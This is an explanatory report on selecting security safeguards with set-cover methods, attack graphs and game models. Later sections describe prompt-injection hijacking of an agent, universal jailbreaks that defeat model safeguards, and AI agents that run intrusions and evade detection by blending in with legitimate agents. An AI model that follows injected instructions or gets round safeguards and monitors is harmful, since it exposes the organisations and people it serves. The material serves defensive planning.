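Diminishing returns do not hold when safeguards work only in combination. Suppose a monitor raises alarms but blocks nothing, and an on-call team can stop an attack only if something alerts it. Each stops 0% of attacks alone, but together they stop 70%. Neither adds any gain at the first step, so the greedy rule selects neither. A simple remedy is to list the pair as one extra row in the map, with their combined cost.

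A safeguard can also provide information that makes another more useful. In an example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, a system has one of two problems, with equal probability, and a specialised tool can resolve only one of them. A diagnostic check resolves neither problem, but if it shows that the system has the one the tool handles, the tool's chance of success rises from a half to one.

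The paper also warns that the greedy guarantee does not automatically carry over to noisy estimates. If a team tests Z against 20 attacks and it stops 14, the best estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The greedy rule should pick P second if the true rate is below 83% and X if it is above, so this test isn't enough to choose between them.

Errors can do more damage on large maps. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (2016) proves that random errors can make the greedy rule choose a very poor core even when safeguards don't overlap. In the proof, a few candidates are valuable, very many are nearly worthless, and the rule uses only a noisy estimate of each possible core's total value. As the core grows, the error in that total can outweigh the difference between a good candidate and a poor one, and with so many poor candidates, some look best by chance.

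More data or a different algorithm can help. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) shows that greedy keeps a fixed-percentage guarantee if the estimates come from enough samples, and that no algorithm can have one with too few samples. *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise* (2025) shows how to convert algorithms that tolerate small errors into versions that keep almost their full guarantee under random noise. On a small map, a team can also rerun the calculation across the range of each estimate, as Huang and colleagues suggest for contested harm levels.

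### Attacks with several steps

An attack that needs several steps fails if the defender blocks any one of them. Suppose that safeguards work perfectly and that an attack has three steps, each with its own copy of the fourteen-technique map. An organisation could adopt X and Y at every step, or P and Q at one step and nothing elsewhere.

| Core | Safeguards | Techniques covered | Chains of three techniques still open |
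|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y at every step | 6 | 36 of 42 (86%) | 8 of 2,744 (0.3%) |
| P and Q at one step | 2 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 0 |

An attacker who picked techniques at random would find one of the eight chains left open by the first core only 0.3% of the time, but an attacker who can choose needs only one. The second core has a third as many safeguards and covers far fewer techniques, yet it stops every chain. For attacks with several steps, the columns of the map should be paths instead of single techniques.

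*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) shows how to find such cuts. An attack graph is a diagram of every route to an attacker's goal. Each point is a situation, such as the attacker controlling a particular computer, and each arrow is an attack step that leads from one situation to another. A program can build the graph from a description of the network by searching all the situations an attacker could reach.

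In their small example, an intruder outside a firewall wants full control of a database computer and has four techniques. The intruder needs three of them, so removing any one of those three would protect the database. After the researchers added two computers and four techniques, the graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows, too many to analyse by eye.

Jha and colleagues call a set of techniques critical if every path to the goal uses at least one of them. Finding the smallest critical set is the *minimum hitting-set problem*, which is set cover in another form: a technique "covers" every path that uses it. Their greedy method works as follows:

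1. Find the technique that appears on the most remaining paths.
2. Add it to the critical set and delete all its arrows from the graph.
3. Repeat until no path leads to the goal.

The method counts two paths as one if they use exactly the same techniques. By the familiar bound, the result is at most H(d) times as large as the optimum, where d is now the largest number of paths that share a technique. But d can be very large. A graph with 20 successive choices between two techniques has more than a million paths, and each technique is on half of them, so H(d) is almost 14. The optimum is two techniques (both options at any one choice), but the bound allows up to 27. If the graph has no loops and no path uses a technique twice, the time needed to count the paths still grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

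After finding a critical set, Jha and colleagues look for the smallest set of safeguards that removes every technique in it. Solving the problem in these two steps can miss the best answer. The smallest critical set might contain two techniques that need separate safeguards, while a larger one contains three that a single safeguard would remove. The smallest critical set might also include a technique that no safeguard addresses. An organisation can avoid both problems by giving each safeguard a 1 for every path on which it removes a step, then solving set cover directly.

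Cutting each path once is enough only if the safeguard making the cut always works. If P and Q stop 70% of attacks at the one step they cover, 30% of chains get through. Adopting P and Q at all three steps would reduce this to 2.7% if failures were independent, but could leave it at 30% if the failures always coincided. A planner can require at least two cuts on every path by changing the 1 on the right-hand side of the set-cover constraint to a 2.

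A safeguard that only detects a step must also trigger a response before the attack finishes. In an invented example in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, an attack causes harm after 50 seconds on average, and detection takes 10 seconds on average. The defender prevents 83% of attacks if the response is immediate, but only 46% if it takes 30 seconds. With the 30-second response, even instant detection would prevent only 55%. A monitor that sends alerts to a person may therefore do little against an automated attack.

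*Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who chooses among steps with uncertain outcomes. Each step has a cost and a chance of success. In the paper's example, an attempt to take over a web server has a 50% chance of working, a 49% chance of having no effect and a 1% chance of crashing the server. The defender picks a set of fixes within a budget, and the program works out the attacker's best plan against the repaired network. It compares sets of fixes by that plan's chance of success and lists the best results for different budgets. The model covers only one exchange, so the defender cannot respond once the attack has begun.

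### Refusals and agents

How much a defender can gain from cutting paths depends on how many steps the attack has. If someone persuades a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, they have the harmful text as soon as the model answers. Prompt filters, the model's refusal and answer filters all act on the same exchange, so shared failures are a serious problem. The person may still have to obtain materials and carry out the instructions, but the chatbot's owner has little control over those steps.

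Hijacking an agent usually takes several steps, and the company controls some of the later ones. In the example of the supplier's offer, the company could let the agent email only approved addresses, or withhold the customer list whenever the agent has read outside material. Either measure would keep the list from the attacker even if the hidden line fooled the model completely. Hidden instructions could therefore remain in the residue as a technique even though an attacker couldn't use them to get the customer list.

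Yang lists several designs of this kind. CaMeL checks permissions before every use of a tool, FIDES tracks which data came from untrusted sources, and Progent restricts which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. These checks do not depend on recognising malicious wording, so they may fail on different attacks from those that get past an AI judge. But Yang's experiment did not include them, and the survey of earlier work found no measurements of how their failures relate to those of other safeguards.

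Permission limits help less when the agent's normal work requires every step the attack uses, as it does when the agent emails customers about suppliers' new offers. The company then has to limit what each message may contain or have someone check messages before they go out.

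## Attackers who switch, and techniques not yet catalogued

An attacker who can't get the customer list out by email may try another route. The weighted residue doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if attackers use the same mix of techniques whichever safeguards the organisation installs.

### A fixed mix and a free switcher

In the weighted fourteen-technique example, a7 and b7 have weight 12 and every other technique has weight 1. Suppose the weights now measure the harm from one successful attack, and safeguards stop every technique they cover. The table compares two kinds of attacker. One tries all fourteen techniques equally often, including those the core stops. The other, an *adaptive attacker*, knows which techniques are still open and uses the most harmful one, without extra effort or expense.

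| Core | Coverage | Average harm per attempt, fixed mix | Harm per attempt, free switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.57 | 12 |
| X, Y | 86% | 1.71 | 12 |
| Z, X | 71% | 0.29 | 1 |
| P, Q | 100% | 0 | 0 |

X and Y prevent a third of the harm from the fixed mix but none of the harm from the free switcher, because a7 and b7 are both still uncovered. Z and X cover fewer techniques but reduce the harm from 12 to 1.

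If even one attempt in ten comes from a free switcher, an organisation with X and Y loses an average of 2.74 per attempt, more than an organisation with no safeguards loses to the fixed mix. A defender who expects only free switchers should minimise the largest uncovered weight, as under the worst-case rules discussed earlier.

### When switching has a price

Switching is rarely free. The open technique may require skills the attacker lacks, take longer, or be more likely to set off an alarm. Suppose the attacker gains as much as the victim loses, and an attempt with any of the twelve ordinary techniques costs the attacker 0.2. The attacker uses the most profitable open technique and leaves if none makes a profit. The harm then depends on what it costs to use a7 or b7:

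| Cost of using a7 or b7 | Harm with no core | Harm with X, Y | Harm with Z, X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 11.5 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the cost of using a7 and b7 is 13, X and Y are the best core in the table, because they stop all twelve ordinary techniques and nobody can profit from a7 or b7. At a cost of 2, X and Y achieve nothing. At 11.5 they do damage, because attackers would have stayed with the ordinary techniques if the core hadn't pushed them towards a7 and b7. A core that works well this year can therefore fail next year, without any change to the organisation, because a technique that was too expensive has become slightly cheaper.

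Detection also makes attacks less profitable. If a monitor stops a share q of the attempts that use a7, and each attempt costs 2, the average profit per attempt is 12(1 − q) − 2, which falls to zero when q is about 83%.

Longer attacks give a monitor more chances to detect them. Suppose an intrusion has 32 steps, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the attack. About 19% of intrusions would succeed. Raising the chance to 10% per step would reduce this to about 3%. In a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) also argue that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success. But they expect agents to be harder to detect than conventional attackers, because agents can vary their behaviour and blend in with an organisation's legitimate agents.

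### How cheap switching has become

Older automated attacks repeat the same steps on every machine, so a single patch can stop them all. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that defenders lose this advantage against an agent that adapts at each step. They describe a campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, and agents did 80–90% of the work. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, although the network was small and weakly defended.

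AISI has since built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse for these tests, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

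Some kinds of switching are still hard for AI attackers. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52% of the tasks that involved evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. GPT-6 Astra also had no success against fully hardened targets. An organisation that detects attackers well can therefore still make the techniques its safeguards leave uncovered harder to use.

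On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record speed and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though it found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). So far, AI seems to be making it easier for attackers to switch among known techniques more than it is producing new ones. That makes the known techniques that the core safeguards leave uncovered more dangerous, and it is also a reason to keep using the catalogues.

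### Switching to a weaker model

Attackers can switch AI models as well as techniques. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But they were getting harder to find. Experts took 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker credits such gains to targeted investment by companies, not to more capable models, and says protection varies widely between subjects and providers. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

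Progress at one company does little to stop an attacker who can use another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of getting four leading models to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but that less than $300 was enough to defeat those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker for whom any of the four models would suffice therefore needed less than $300, however much the other two companies had improved their safeguards.

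Attackers can also switch to models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't monitor or suspend someone who runs the model on their own computers. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A safeguard that exists only in the best closed models may therefore delay some attackers by months without stopping them.

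### Can repeated testing close every gap?

A defender can also look for open attacks and repair them before anyone switches to them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this process is enough. They count individual attacks, not techniques. An attack here is a particular prompt or conversation, together with the documents and tools available to the model at the time. Testing proceeds in rounds, under three conditions:

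- **Discovery:** in each round, every attack that still works has at least a chance ε of being found.
- **Repair:** the defender fixes whatever testing finds before the next round.
- **Retention:** later updates never undo an earlier fix.

An open attack then survives each round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over N attacks gives

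P(any attack is still open after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

The bound shrinks towards zero, so testing eventually closes the whole surface, provided it is finite. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, the bound gives:

| Rounds of testing | Chance that any attack is still open |
|---|---|
| 100 | No useful limit |
| 150 | At most 46% |
| 200 | At most 3.5% |
| 250 | At most 0.3% |

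At one round a week, 200 rounds take nearly four years. A thousand times as many attacks would add only about 135 rounds, but reducing ε from 5% to 1% would require about five times as many rounds. The number of rounds therefore depends much more on how hard it is to find the hardest attack than on how many attacks there are.

Broad repairs can save a lot of time. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair fixes only the attack tested, fixing all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds. A repair that succeeds only half the time halves the effective ε, which roughly doubles the average number of rounds, as long as failed repairs do no other damage.

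The discovery condition is demanding because testers have blind spots. If nobody ever tests long conversations, ε is zero for attacks that need one, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them. Majumdar and Chavan allow the chance of discovery to fall over time, but not too quickly. If the chance in round t is 1/t, testing eventually finds the attack. If it is 1/t², starting from the second round, there is a 50% chance that testing never finds it, however long the programme lasts. A company that tests heavily before launch and then cuts back may see its chance of discovery fall too quickly.

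Further training can also weaken a model's earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing set of past attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless requests that it must allow. Without the harmless requests, a filter that blocked everything would pass. OpenAI similarly tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. These tests guard against the return of known failures but give less assurance about variations on them.

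### A surface that keeps growing

The theorem for a finite attack surface doesn't carry over to a system that keeps gaining new abilities. A longer memory allows longer conversations, and a new tool is one more thing an attacker can misuse through an injected instruction. Majumdar and Chavan show that each attack can still be closed eventually, even though some attack is open at every moment.

Suppose one new attack becomes possible each week and the defender closes each one two weeks later. After the first week, two attacks are always open, so an attacker who keeps switching to the newest one never has to stop. Now suppose two attacks appear per round and testing has a 5% chance per round of finding each open attack. An attack then stays open for 20 rounds on average, and about 40 are open at any time. More testing reduces that number but can't bring it to zero while new attacks keep arriving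 and take time to find.

A defender who can't close every gap may still make searching for one unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The defender first pays for two capabilities: finding a weakness at rate m, and ending a successful attack at rate μ. The attacker then chooses how much effort a to put into searching, and finds the weakness at rate r·a. If the attacker finds it first, the compromise lasts 1/μ on average and earns the attacker v per unit of time. With a cost of c per unit of effort, the attacker's expected profit is

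(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − c·a

The first small amount of effort is worth vr/(mμ) per unit. If that is no more than c, searching doesn't pay at all. The attacker therefore stays away when

m·μ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c

Otherwise the attacker searches, and the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ). In the invented units that Majumdar and Chavan use, v is 4 and the other quantities start at 1. The table shows what happens if the attacker's cost changes and the defender does nothing:

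| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Product m·μ needed to deter | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 75% |
| 0.125 | 32 | 82% |

When attacks become four times cheaper, the defender has to double both discovery and repair, or quadruple one, to deter the same attacker. That may cost more than it saves. With a loss of 8 per unit of compromised time and an attacker's cost of 1, full deterrence is the cheapest policy only if an extra unit of discovery costs at most 1 or an extra unit of repair costs at most 0.25. If discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6, the defender does best to buy nothing. Between these limits, the defender should buy more of one or both and accept that attacks will continue.

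When attacks are cheap, the defender's best plan shifts spending towards repair. In one experiment, discovery cost 0.6 per unit, repair cost 1.2, and the attacker's cost was 0.125. The best plan bought no extra discovery and made repair 2.4 times as fast. A defender who could buy only discovery had an expected time under compromise of 0.79 and total spending and losses of 6.57. The best plan reduced these to 0.30 and 4.10.

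This advice depends on harm building up over time. It applies when an intruder quietly uses a company's computers for months, but not when an attacker steals a customer list, because ending the attacker's access an hour later doesn't bring the list back. The game also has only one weakness for the attacker to search for. An attacker with several to choose from would compare them, so deterring attacks on one may send the attacker to another. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from data on real attacks.

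### The case for following the attacks

Planning ahead may seem wasted if attackers keep moving and their costs keep changing. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) argue that a defender who only reacts to attacks can do almost as well as one who planned perfectly.

In their model, a defender divides a fixed security budget among the routes in a network. Money spent on a route makes it more expensive to attack but never closes it. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget towards the routes the attacker used. The defender doesn't need to know in advance which routes exist or what the attacker wants, while the attacker knows exactly how the defender has divided the budget.

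Barth and colleagues compare this with the best fixed division of the budget, chosen with full knowledge of the network. With n routes that are equally hard to defend, scaled so that one unit of budget adds one unit to the attacker's cost, a budget of B and T attacks, following the attacks gives the attacker an extra average profit of at most

B · √(ln n / 2T) + B · (ln n + 1)/T

For 100 routes, this limit is 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and about 5% after 1,000. After ten attacks the limit is larger than the whole budget, so it guarantees nothing useful. The defender also has to avoid reacting only to the latest attack. Barth and colleagues recommend considering all past attacks, with less weight on older ones.

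Following attacks has an advantage when the plan is wrong. If only one of many identical-looking routes leads to anything valuable, a planner who doesn't know which one has to spread the budget evenly, while a defender who watches the attacker soon learns where to spend it.

The fourteen-technique example shows the same advantage. Suppose a free switcher makes ten attempts against an organisation that can afford two safeguards. If the organisation plans by count and adopts X and Y, it loses 12 on each attempt, or 120 in total. If it instead starts with nothing and adds a safeguard after each of the first two attacks, it loses much less. The first attack uses a7 and causes a loss of 12. If the organisation responds with Z, and then with X after the next attack, its total loss is 21. If it responds with P, the attacker moves to b7, the organisation adds Q, and the total is 24 with nothing left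 open. Planning by weight and adopting Z and X from the start would have limited the loss to 10. Responding to attacks is therefore worse here than planning by weight, but far better than planning by count.

All of this assumes that the organisation survives the early attacks. At $10,000 per unit of harm, the first loss in the example is $120,000, which many companies could absorb. A company with $5 million in reserves could not absorb the $12 million attack considered earlier, so it would never get to use what it learned. Even if each attack had just a 2% chance of destroying the organisation, only 13% of organisations would survive the 100 attacks after which the guarantee becomes meaningful. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reactive defence is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks because there is no next round.

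They also assume that the defender can move the budget freely between attacks, which was easier to believe in 2009. An agent can attack many organisations at once and change technique within minutes, while a company may need weeks to approve and install a safeguard. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports an NCSC official's warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

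An organisation can avoid some early losses by learning from other victims. Omondi's rule of fixing known-exploited flaws first works this way, since somebody else has usually suffered the first attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange through which AI companies, cloud providers and others would share signs of attacks by agents. Sharing helps less if the attacker strikes everyone in the same week, and it doesn't help the first victims. An organisation still has to plan ahead for losses it couldn't survive, even though the plan will rest on guesses about likelihood and harm.

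### Coverage gets out of date

The list of known techniques also changes while an organisation is putting its core in place. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 in May 2026. A core that covered 60 of the original 66 (91%) but none of the 35 additions would cover only 59% of the later list.

| New techniques that the old core also addresses | Coverage of the later list |
|---|---|
| 0 of 35 | 59% |
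| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 32 | 91% |

The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic for a core of broad safeguards. Restricting an agent's permissions, for instance, may limit the damage from a technique that nobody had described when the organisation adopted the restriction. But a filter that recognises particular wording, or a check on one kind of tool, could easily miss most of the 35 added techniques. The core would need to address 32 of them to keep its original coverage.

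A fall in coverage doesn't always mean that an organisation has become less safe. Some additions to the catalogue describe attacks that were possible all along, so the earlier figure of 91% was too high. Others become relevant only when the organisation adopts a new kind of system. A company that introduces its first agent between catalogue releases should recalculate its coverage that day.

New techniques may at first have few recorded links to safeguards, so before buying a new safeguard, an organisation should check whether adjusting one it already owns would be enough.

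### Estimating what nobody has seen

An organisation can roughly estimate how often it will meet a technique that isn't on its list. The method is called the Good–Turing estimate, after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while working on wartime codes. If a record contains n observations, and f₁ of the techniques in it appear exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is a new technique ≈ f₁ / n

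In an invented example, a security team records 200 attacks, each labelled with one main technique. They involve 40 techniques, of which 12 appear only once. Dividing 12 by 200 gives an estimate that about 6% of future attacks will use a technique that isn't in the record.

We can see why this works by treating each attack in turn as the latest and checking whether its technique appears among the other 199. Twelve of the 200 attacks are the only examples of their techniques, so each would have looked new to a team that had seen all the others. Across all 200 checks, the team would have met a new technique 6% of the time.

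If each attack has a 6% chance of using a technique the team has never recorded, the team has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one such technique in its next 50 attacks. A technique can be new to one company but already known elsewhere, so comparing the team's record with ATLAS or ATT&CK would show which of the 12 are missing from those public catalogues.

The estimate gives the frequency of new techniques but not their harm. Suppose the team knows only the fourteen techniques in the example, and its core is Z and X. Known techniques then cause an average harm of 0.29 per attempt. Suppose also that 6% of attempts use unknown techniques that the core doesn't stop, and that each of these attempts causes a harm of 12. The average rises to 0.99, and the unknown techniques account for nearly three quarters of it. If their harm were only 1, the average would be 0.33. The team has no data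 for choosing between these figures.

Adaptive attackers make the frequency unreliable as well. Good–Turing assumes that future attacks come from the same mix as past ones, but blocking common techniques encourages attackers to look for others. The record also omits undetected attacks, and new techniques may be the most likely to go unnoticed. Six per cent is therefore better read as a rough lower figure than as a forecast, and a team should recalculate it after any major change to its defences.

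Since nobody can add a column for an unknown technique, set cover doesn't count protection against one. The safeguards most likely to help are those that limit what an attacker can achieve by any method. A limit on whom an agent may email, for example, applies whether or not the trick that fooled the agent is in ATLAS. Tested backups help a company recover deleted files even if it doesn't know how the attacker got in. A planner has to reserve places for such measures before running the greedy rule, because the map may show them adding no coverage.
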